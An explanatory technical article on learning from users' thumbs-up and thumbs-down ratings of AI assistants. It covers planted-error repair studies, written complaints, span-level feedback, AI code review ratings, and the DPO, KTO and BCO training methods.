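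Any number of the ten claims may be wrong, so 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different sets of errors could explain a thumbs-down, though some are much more likely than others. Suppose each claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong and users press thumbs-down whenever an answer contains an error. About 26% of answers then get a thumbs-down, and 87% of those contain exactly one error. A thumbs-down raises the chance that any particular claim is wrong from 3% to only 11%. When a company applies one label to a whole answer in training, it in effect treats every claim in a thumbs-down answer as wrong, and in this example it would be mistaken about 89% of those claims.

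All ten claims may also be true. The user may have disliked the tone, or wanted something the assistant refused to do. Or the assistant may have accurately summarised a document that was out of date. In that case the fault lies in the document collection, and changing the model would not fix it.

### Repairing planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a model's repairs improve as it learns more about a fault. They took 500 difficult prompts, such as programming, mathematics and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 that they assumed to be correct. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer while changing as little as possible. It did this four times per answer, with a different kind of error each time:

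- swapping a cause and its effect
- deleting an essential detail
- replacing a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as a condition in a program.

In one example of a deleted detail, a command to remove inactive users from a database became a command to remove all of them.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) tried to repair the resulting 2,000 answers. Each model revised the answers both without feedback and with short messages like those a user might type. Some messages said only that something was wrong ("Nope."), some named the problem ("I think you mixed up cause and effect"), and some gave the fix. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had access to the right fix and judged whether each revision had made it.

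| What the message told the model | Errors the large model fixed | Errors the small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| This is the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| This is the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare signal gave both models roughly a third of the benefit of the full fix. Naming the problem gave the small model about half of the full fix's benefit and the large model about 70%.

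The figures for the large model are less certain than they look. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried the two less informative messages on only 400 answers each, so the rows of the table come from different samples. An appendix gives the large model a success rate of 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% with the bare signal and 90.9% with the problem named, apparently all on the smaller sample. By these figures, the bare signal added 3.2 points, or about 13 answers, which could be chance. Naming the problem added 9.2 points, nearly three times as much. For swapped causes and effects, the bare signal lowered the success rate by 5.2 points. The small model's results also vary within the paper, but its gain from the full fix is above 30 points in every version.

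The experiment makes the bare signal look more useful than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, every answer contained an error, so "Nope." was always true. A real thumbs-down may come from a user who is mistaken or who disliked the tone, and because the experiment included no correct answers, it couldn't measure how often a false complaint leads a model to make a correct answer wrong. Second, the model could see the prompt and the faulty answer, whereas an engineer looking at a stored thumbs-down may have neither.

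The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without any feedback, because a careful reader can find most such errors in the answer itself. For example, anyone who follows a program's code can see a reversed condition. The tenant's wrong notice period can't be found this way, because the summary reads well and only the agreement contradicts it. So when feedback doesn't give an error's location, a capable model can often find the error by rechecking the answer, but not if that requires a source the model doesn't have.

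People checked parts of this procedure. They confirmed that 92.2% of 64 answers with planted errors were wrong. Their verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error agreed closely with the AI judge's, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The dispute over written complaints

Users sometimes explain what was wrong in their next message, and a company can learn far more from that explanation than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Researchers disagree about whether training on these complaints improves a model.

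Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for complaints in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS-chat-1M, from a website where people compare models, and WildChat. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to the original request, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then chose between the two new answers.

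The answer that took account of the complaint won only 48% of the time on LMSYS-chat-1M and 44% on WildChat. When the reward model's input included the original request but not the complaint, these figures fell to 19% and 9%.

That fall suggests that many complaints add a wish that the original request did not contain. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user gets a plot and then asks for a label on its vertical axis. The label makes the plot better for that user, but the first request didn't call for it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues met the same problem with a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. They had a model judge which real complaints would improve the answer for anyone, and it selected only 47.9% of them. The complaint is thus part of the item context. If a company stores the vegan recipe as the ideal answer to a plain request for a pasta recipe,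 it teaches the model to guess at wishes that most users don't have.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 rewritten answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table compares models trained on answers rewritten without and with the complaint. Higher scores are better.

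| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely. They conclude that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

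Some of that noise came from how the researchers found complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini for this too, and in 109 whole conversations that they also labeled themselves, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback by their own labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback works but automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the large model's revisions of the planted errors, one made with the full fix and one without feedback. The judge preferred the revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest ties, even though the revisions with feedback had fixed more errors. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge should always have chosen that revision but did so 54.6% of the time.

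The judge could recognise the errors when it compared an original answer with a tampered version of it, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. Two separate revisions are harder to compare because they differ in many ways, and a larger share of the changes made without feedback were to style, such as better formatting. The judge often seems to have rewarded these style changes and missed the remaining error.

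Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints. The large model resolved 89% of them when given the complaint and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision with feedback had succeeded, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These results are much weaker evidence than those from planted errors, because people's agreement with the AI's verdicts on whether a revision had resolved a complaint was only 0.24. A revision also counted as successful if it made the change requested in the complaint, which favours the model that had been given the complaint.

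This reply addresses only part of Liu and colleagues' case. It gives a good reason to distrust comparisons in which an AI picks the better of two long answers, and the judge that scored WildBench may also have missed some repairs. But a missed repair would leave a score unchanged, so missed repairs cannot easily explain a fall from 51.7 to 31.8. The two groups also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared feedback with a new answer written from the request alone, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared it with a revision of the faulty answer. Starting again may be better than either kind of revision when the old answer came from a weak model, as many of those in LMSYS-chat-1M did.

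Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, but they expect their findings to carry over to training. There is good evidence from planted errors that a specific complaint helps a model repair the answer it concerns, but it remains open whether training on the repaired answers makes a model better for other users. To settle this, researchers would have to train on both kinds of answer and have experts check individual claims in the results. That would be expensive, since annotators in a small trial by Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it very hard to compare long answers on unfamiliar subjects.

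### What finer feedback costs

Companies could ask users to mark the faulty passages in an answer. Researchers have tried this with paid annotators.

The cleanest test of location alone used an automatic toxicity scorer instead of human feedback. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less offensive text. In one version, the model received a single score at the end of the text. In the other, it received a score after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had changed the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence scores added up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the second version differed only in showing where the toxicity had arisen. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence scores. The texts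 were only a few dozen words long, and locating a fault should matter more in longer ones.

Wu and colleagues then collected feedback from people. Workers marked irrelevant passages and false statements in answers several sentences long. For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question. A model trained on the marked errors made fewer factual errors and left out less information than one trained on the rankings. On overall quality, evaluators preferred it for 61 of 200 questions and the other model for 49, and called the rest ties. This difference could be due to chance.

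Finer feedback can also be worse than an overall rating. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied AI-made images. Their finer feedback consisted of scores for qualities such as brightness or realism, with no indication of where in the image they applied. They trained some reward models only on people's overall satisfaction with about 5,000 images. Others first learned to predict up to twelve qualities, which an AI model had scored. The models trained only on overall satisfaction predicted people's judgements better and at a lower cost.

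Collins and colleagues then invented a standard of quality that depended on exactly three attributes. Training on those three attributes beat training on the overall verdict, but training on the wrong attributes did much worse. Similarly, a company that adds a menu of reasons to its thumbs-down button will collect tidy but useless data if the menu omits what users care about. Finer questions also take longer to answer. People needed 53 seconds on average to say which of two images they preferred overall, and 186 seconds in total to compare them on eight qualities. For one of the eight, how funny the images were, they were unsure 98.6% of the time.

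Marking passages in a text seems to add less work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators read two long answers and choose the better one, which took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also had to highlight what they liked and disliked and tick reasons, the task took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Most of the effort evidently went into reading the answers and forming an opinion. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

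The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the answers, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and used the versions before and after each rewrite as a preference pair. After training on these pairs, the model scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, compared with 1465 after training on the annotators' ordinary choices between two answers. That gap means it would win about 73% of direct comparisons, although the margin of error includes a nearly even split. A model trained on rewrites of only the first disliked passage in each answer scored 1525. Marking even one disliked passage per answer may therefore be more useful for training than choosing between two answers, but the difference is uncertain.

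People rarely mark exactly the same words. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact passages, even though their annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better. They argue that annotators who mark different faults don't necessarily disagree, since nobody had asked them to find every fault. In examples from *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), a study of drafts of scientific papers, some annotators noticed the same unsupported claim but highlighted passages of different lengths, and others marked nothing. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with exact boundaries, but found reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. A sentence is therefore a more reliable unit than the exact words a person selects.

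An AI model could also locate the faults. *Text2Grad* (2025) used GPT-4o to critique each summary and pick out up to two good and two poor phrases for use in training. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. A company could run such a model on every answer that gets a thumbs-down. The model might find a real error, but not necessarily the one that bothered the user.

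Everyone who marked passages in these studies was a paid worker with instructions. Wu and colleagues warn that users of a released product don't always give clean feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether the user who asked a question could mark passages instead of giving a thumb. The 9% figure doesn't show whether users could do this, because it applies to annotators who had already spent seven minutes reading. Selecting a sentence adds proportionally much more for a user who would otherwise click once and leave.

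### Code review, where ratings have a location

AI code review shows how ratings can be useful when the software supplies their location. Before a change to a program goes live, a colleague usually reviews it. Many companies now also have an AI system comment on particular lines, and programmers can rate each comment. Each rating therefore applies to a sentence or two about a known piece of code. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, thumbs on individual comments helped the company identify key issues with its AI reviewer.

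*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a system that Google released to all its programmers in October 2023. It looks for breaches of Google's coding guidelines. Each comment is attached to specific lines in a saved version of a file and links to the relevant guideline. Programmers can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and reviewers can also press "Please fix", which Google counts as positive feedback.

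During early testing, the share of positive ratings stuck at about 54%. The team asked 15 programmers to examine around 370 rated comments without seeing the original ratings. They found several causes of poor comments:

- Some guidelines covered so many topics that the author could not tell which one applied.
- Some were contentious, or had exceptions that the system had not learned.
- Some comments were simply wrong about the code.
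- Others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop.

A thumbs-down looks the same in all these cases. The team could tell them apart because it had the code, the line and the guideline for every rating.

The review identified 17 guidelines that produced comments nobody could usefully act on. Leaving those comments out raised the share of positive ratings from 54% to 66% among users and from 60% to 74% among examiners. Google calculated both increases on the comments it had used to choose the 17 guidelines, so the gain on new comments could be smaller. After the team suppressed five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries of common guidelines, the system reached its target of 80%.

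Uber's reviewer, uReview, keeps a similar record. According to *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), programmers mark a comment "Useful" or "Not Useful" and can add a note. Uber stores the rating with the type of comment, the component that wrote it and that component's confidence score. The company learned from these records that programmers dislike comments about style and minor readability problems but value those about bugs and missing error handling. It now suppresses the types of comment that were rated badly, and it tests later versions on files that received badly rated comments. Programmers who interact with the tool mark 75% of its comments as useful.

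Most comments still get no rating. Google's programmers rated about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in the review system and 2% of those shown in their code editor. *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) also reports feedback on about 10% of uReview's roughly 25,000 weekly comments. That gives about 2,500 pieces of feedback a week, which a company can sort by rule or by team. Uber passes the results to the teams that write the rules, so they can revise rules that programmers dislike.

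When a comment is tied to a specific place in the code, a company can also check whether programmers acted on it, even if nobody rated it. Google compared the code at the time of each comment with the final version and estimated that programmers had resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments, far more than they had rated positively. Uber runs its reviewer five times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if no similar one appears. By this measure, programmers address about 67% of the comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports a rate of 38.7% at the software company Atlassian. The companies measure this in different ways, so these rates can't be used to rank their reviewers.

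Location does not explain a rating, however. *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice* (Karakaya, Torun and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,604 AI code review comments at the home appliance maker Beko. Programmers there had to decide on every comment before they could finish a change, so the labels don't depend on who felt like rating. They marked 67% of the comments as fixed and 33% as "wontFix". The researchers gave three AI models each comment, along with the code and a description of the change, and asked whether the comment was useful. The models matched the programmers' labels only 44% to 62% of the time, while calling every comment useful would have matched 67%.

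The models may have been poor judges, but Karakaya and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a programmer may reject a correct comment because a deadline is close or other work matters more. A director of software engineering at Beko told them that such pressures strongly influenced the labels. These pressures aren't visible in the code, so a company can learn about them only if the programmer gives a reason.

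Code review is also an unusually favourable case, because the raters are experts, the faults tend to recur, and a company can often stop a bad type of comment by switching off one rule. An assistant's wrong statement about a notice period doesn't come from such a rule, but a precise record would still let an engineer find out whether the assistant had misread the agreement or never received the right page.

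### The minimum record

Together, these studies suggest that a record needs seven pieces of information before an engineer can reliably act on a thumbs-down, though no study has tested the whole list. The table applies the list to the tenant's summary.

| Information | The tenant's case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer ID | The first summary, before she asked for another | Nobody knows which answer she rated |
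| Selected span | The sentence about notice | Somebody has to check all eight sentences |
| Reason | "Contradicts my document" | A false statement looks the same as an irritating tone |
| Prompt and earlier turns | Her request, and a message saying that she plans to move out | Nobody knows what she wanted |
| Sources retrieved | The agreement, as the assistant received it | Nobody can check the notice period |
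| Settings | Short answers, web search off | A new attempt may run under different conditions |
| Model version | The exact version that wrote the summary | Nobody can tell whether an update has already fixed the fault |

Selecting a span should be optional, because some faults have no location. If the summary had left out the notice period, the tenant would have had nothing to highlight. Wu and colleagues let workers report missing information for the whole answer and mark the source sentences it should have used. An assistant could likewise offer "something is missing" as a reason and let the user point to the relevant part of the document.

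Even with a complete record, an engineer may not reproduce the fault on the first try, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same settings. The engineer would need to run the request several times, as Uber does with its reviewer. If the wrong notice period appears in two attempts out of ten, the engineer can apply a fix and see whether the error becomes rarer.

The user has to supply only the span and the reason. The company's software can record the other five automatically, so a plain thumbs-down could come with nearly everything an engineer needs to reproduce the fault. The main obstacle is privacy, particularly for the sources, which in this case include a signed contract with the tenant's name and address. A company could ask the user's permission to keep only the clause that the disputed sentence relies on, but it would first need to know which sentence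 she disputes.

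## Learning algorithms: how a model is trained on single ratings

Standard training uses preference pairs, in which one answer is marked as better than another. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the company only one answer and one label. The company can train a classifier to predict ratings and use its score as a reward, or it can train the assistant directly on the ratings with a method that doesn't require pairs.

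### Why the standard method needs pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen copy, the reference model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the log-ratio is

r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. A log-ratio of 0 means that training has left the answer's probability unchanged, and a log-ratio of 4 means that the answer is now e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

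DPO loss = −log σ(β·r(x, y₁) − β·r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1, that controls how far the model moves from the reference model. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

DPO needs both answers to belong to the same prompt because of how it defines reward. In its theory, an answer's reward is β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Computing that term is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels the term. A single rated answer has no second reward to subtract, so a training method needs some other zero point.

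Training on pairs also has a weakness, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of 4 and 0 give the same loss as −1 and −5, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) links this to outputs that drift away from the expected patterns.

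### Predicting the rating

A rating classifier reads a conversation and an answer and returns p, the estimated probability of a thumbs-up. With t = 1 for a thumbs-up and t = 0 for a thumbs-down, developers usually train it on the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[t·log p + (1 − t)·log(1 − p)]

If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 when the user presses thumbs-up and 2.30 when the user presses thumbs-down. The average loss over many ratings is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of thumbs-up among answers of that kind. Reinforcement learning can then use the classifier's score like that of any other reward model.

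When one label is rare, a classifier can have a low average loss without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If one answer in a thousand gets a positive reaction, a classifier that predicts 0.1% for every answer has an average loss of only 0.008. Developers therefore often raise the share of rare examples in the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of positives from about 0.1% to 10% for a classifier at Meta. This multiplies the odds that the classifier predicts by about 111, so a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The scores can still be used as a reward, which requires only the order of the answers, and that should stay the same, but they no longer give the probability of a positive reaction.

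Treating silence as a negative does more damage, because the classifier then estimates the chance that a user both likes an answer and reacts to it. For example, users might like 90% of answers about code and react to 2% of those they like, while they like 60% of small talk and react to 10% of what they like. The classifier would then score code at 1.8% and small talk at 6%, even though users like the code answers more often. Such differences between topics do little harm if training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the same distortion can arise within one prompt, for example if a warm closing line makes satisfied users more likely to react. Meta's classifier, which counted every answer without a reaction as a negative, penalised some justified refusals.

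Wang and colleagues, in their work on clicks, copies and skips, try to correct this with a second classifier that estimates how readily users react. It lets them divide answers that got no reaction among three groups: those that users liked, those that users disliked and would not have reacted to anyway, and those that users disliked although they were ready to react to a good answer. For example, an answer might get no reaction when there was an estimated 80% chance that the user liked it and a 10% chance that the user was ready to react. The chance of no reaction is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92, and the chance that the user liked the answer but didn't react is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The method therefore counts the answer as 78% of a positive example (0.72 / 0.92) and 22% of a negative one, whereas the simple approach would count it as wholly negative.

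Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the right loss on average if the estimated group probabilities are correct. The identification problem makes that condition hard to meet, since 10% approval with 80% readiness produces as many reactions as 80% approval with 10% readiness. Their experiments used reactions simulated from public datasets in which the true preferences were known.

A company with a thumbs-down button has explicit negative examples, so it can leave unrated answers out of the training data. Its classifier then predicts whether a rating will be positive. Ranking answers by this prediction gives the correct order as long as dissatisfied users are over- or under-represented among raters to the same degree for every answer.

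### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains the assistant itself on answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO starts from the same log-ratio r as DPO. In place of the missing second answer, it uses a reference point, z₀, which is the average log-ratio of the answers the model in training would itself give. Generating new answers at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, such as the tenant's request with a pasta recipe written for someone else. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero.

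The reference point, z₀, discourages crude changes to the model. If training makes a liked answer more likely only by making all the model's answers more cheerful, z₀ should rise too, so the liked answer gains little relative to it.

The next step gives each answer a value, with one function for liked answers and its mirror image for disliked ones:

liked: v = λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀))

disliked: v = λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r))

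The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each class of answer counts. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value, so lowering the loss raises the value.

With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 4, a reference point of 1 and both weights at 1, the answer's log-ratio is 3 above the reference point, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. If the user liked the answer, its value is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and training raises the value by making the answer even more likely. If the user disliked it, its value is σ(−0.3) = 0.426, and training raises the value by making the answer less likely. The push is equally strong at first in both cases, at 0.1 × 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.024 per unit of log-ratio. The push on the liked answer then weakens as its log-ratio rises, while the push on the disliked answer grows slightly, to 0.025, as its log-ratio falls to the reference point, and weakens after that.

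Both curves are almost flat far from the reference point. A liked answer with a log-ratio 40 below z₀ gets a push of about 0.002, less than a tenth of the maximum, so it barely affects training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can help if the user pressed the wrong button, but can hurt if the answer is the kind that the model has yet to learn.

Class weights correct for unequal numbers of liked and disliked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving liked answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones. With ten disliked answers for every liked one, each liked answer would count 10 to 15 times as much as a disliked one. Claude gets roughly four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so each thumbs-down would count 2.7 to 4 times as much as a thumbs-up. According to prospect theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but the recommended weights do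 not reflect this, since they give liked answers at least as much total weight as disliked ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving disliked answers more weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

The weights also determine what share of raters must approve of an answer for training to encourage it. If many people rate the same answer and a share s of them approve, the total upward push is proportional to λ_D·s and the total downward push to λ_U·(1 − s). With equal weights, training encourages any answer that more than half of its raters like. If a thumbs-down counts four times as much as a thumbs-up, the threshold rises to 80%, so training discourages an answer that 75% of its raters like.

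KTO keeps pushing up the probability of any answer above the threshold, however likely the answer has already become. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, it pushes an answer with 60% approval a fifth as hard as one with 100%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO settles contradictory feedback in the majority's favour, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Tests of KTO on split pairs

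Ethayarajh and colleagues had no thumbs ratings, so they took preference pairs and labelled the better answer in each pair desirable and the worse one undesirable. They call this a naive assumption, since the worse answer can still be a good one.

In one test, researchers trained a model called Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

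| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO on both answers of each pair | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |

The last row is closest to thumbs ratings, because the model was trained on only one answer to each prompt and half as much data. But the method was sensitive to its settings. Halving the weight of liked answers cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

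The researchers also compared KTO with DPO on two families of models, Llama and Pythia, with GPT-4 judging the answers. After initial training on good examples, KTO was competitive with DPO at sizes from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Without that initial training, KTO did better than DPO on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and about the same on the Pythia models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO did better than DPO even after the researchers threw away 90% of the liked answers and adjusted the weights.

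A further test used Mistral-7B, trained on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. When trained using KTO with one answer per prompt, the model won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own good answers, against 60.0% when trained using DPO, although KTO used 72% less data. The margins of error are nearly four points each, so they overlap.

These results show that a model can learn from labels on single answers. They are weaker evidence about learning from users' ratings, because the researchers chose at random which answers to keep, so a prompt about code was as likely to come with a liked answer as a prompt about poetry. When users rate answers themselves, some kinds of prompt get mostly thumbs-up and others mostly thumbs-down, and a model can mistake a hard topic for a bad answer.

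### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) showed in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that ordinary classification and DPO are closely related. Their method, BCO, uses β times the log-ratio as the score of a classifier that should return 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The score is computed from the assistant's own probabilities, so there is no separate classifier.

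Let a be the score of a liked answer and b the score of a disliked answer to the same prompt. The DPO loss is −log σ(a − b), and the classification loss is −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). Written out, they are

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(b−a))

classification loss = log(1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b)

The second expression has two extra terms, both positive, so the classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. This does not guarantee that the DPO loss itself falls at every step, and Jung and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

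The classification loss can be much larger than the DPO loss. If the liked answer scores 3 and the disliked one 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classification loss is 1.36, mostly because the disliked answer's score is still positive. Jung and colleagues reduce the gap with a *reward shift*, which subtracts from each score the midpoint between the average scores of liked and disliked answers. Here the midpoint is 2, so the shifted scores are 1 and −1, and the classification loss falls to 0.63. The DPO loss stays at 0.13 because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

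BCO's shift serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point, but it can be negative, whereas KTO's estimate stops at zero. When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO, the reference point fell to zero early and stayed there, and they argue that this keeps the model too close to its starting point. BCO also keeps learning from answers that have little effect under KTO. For a liked answer with a score of −4 relative to the zero point, BCO's push is about 56 times as strong as KTO's. The stronger push helps if the label is right but does more harm if the user pressed the wrong button.

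Mixed ratings also affect BCO and KTO differently. If 60% of raters like an answer and both labels have equal weight, BCO's loss is lowest when the shifted score corresponds to a probability of 60%. BCO training stops raising the score at that point, while KTO training keeps raising it.

Jung and colleagues first tested BCO on split pairs. It performed about as well as DPO, and KTO usually did worse than both. They then used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators scored single answers for helpfulness, mostly on prompts from real users. They turned a score of 4 into a thumbs-up and anything lower into a thumbs-down, which made 39% of the labels positive. These labels resemble thumbs more closely than split pairs do, because both answers to a prompt can be bad. With GPT-4o as judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models they trained.

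They also trained two models that had already been through preference training and tested them on public benchmarks. The scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, as judged by an AI model.

| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 26.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 47.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
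| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.4% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 30.5% |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of roughly two points, so BCO's lead over DPO there is uncertain. On AlpacaEval, none of the three methods improved the Qwen model.

KTO does worse here than in the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Jung and colleagues used the same rate for every method in these benchmark runs, a tenth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend as a starting point for KTO. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used one rate for both methods in their own comparisons, so this can't be the whole explanation.

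The proof that connects classification to DPO assumes that the liked and disliked answers are to the same prompts, which isn't true of users' ratings. Suppose an assistant gets 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down on writing tasks, and 20 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down on programming tasks. A model can then reduce its loss by raising the scores of all writing answers and lowering those of all programming answers, without learning what makes an answer to either kind of task good.

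The first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, includes a correction for this, which the 2025 version leaves out. The correction estimates the chance of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone, then multiplies the weight of each thumbs-down by the chance of a thumbs-up divided by the chance of a thumbs-down. In the example, a thumbs-down counts 80/20 = 4 times on a writing task and 20/80 = 0.25 times on a programming task. The 20 thumbs-down on writing then have a total weight of 80, and the 80 on programming have a total weight of 20. These totals match the thumbs-up, so the topic no longer predicts the label. The drawback is that any careless thumbs-down on writing tasks also count four times. Jung and colleagues tested the correction on thumbs simulated from UltraFeedback's scores, and they name the lack of benchmarks with real binary ratings as the main limitation of their work.

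Later papers extend single-label training to other kinds of model and to individual users. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, adapts a model to one person by using that person's data as positive examples and other people's data as implicit negative examples. Much of what suits other people also suits this person, so the loss function corrects for the overlap to avoid penalising knowledge that everyone needs.

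### One label for every word

An assistant writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

r(x, y) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

KTO and BCO apply the user's label to this sum, so each token's log-ratio gets the same push. In the KTO example above, the push is +0.024 if the user liked the answer and −0.024 if she disliked it. When the tenant presses thumbs-down, training pushes down the probability of the seven correct sentences as well as the one that gives the wrong notice period. If she had missed the error and pressed thumbs-up, training would have pushed up the probability of the wrong notice period.

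Training still changes the probabilities of some tokens more than others. If the model already gave a word such as "the" a probability close to 1, that probability hardly changes. But if the model gave the correct rent and the wrong notice period about the same probability, the label doesn't distinguish between them.

DPO also works with whole answers, but a good pair can focus training on the fault. If two summaries are identical up to the notice period, the increase and decrease in the probability of the shared opening cancel, and training acts only from the point where the summaries diverge. The preference pairs that CH-Wang and colleagues made from marked and rewritten passages benefit from this.

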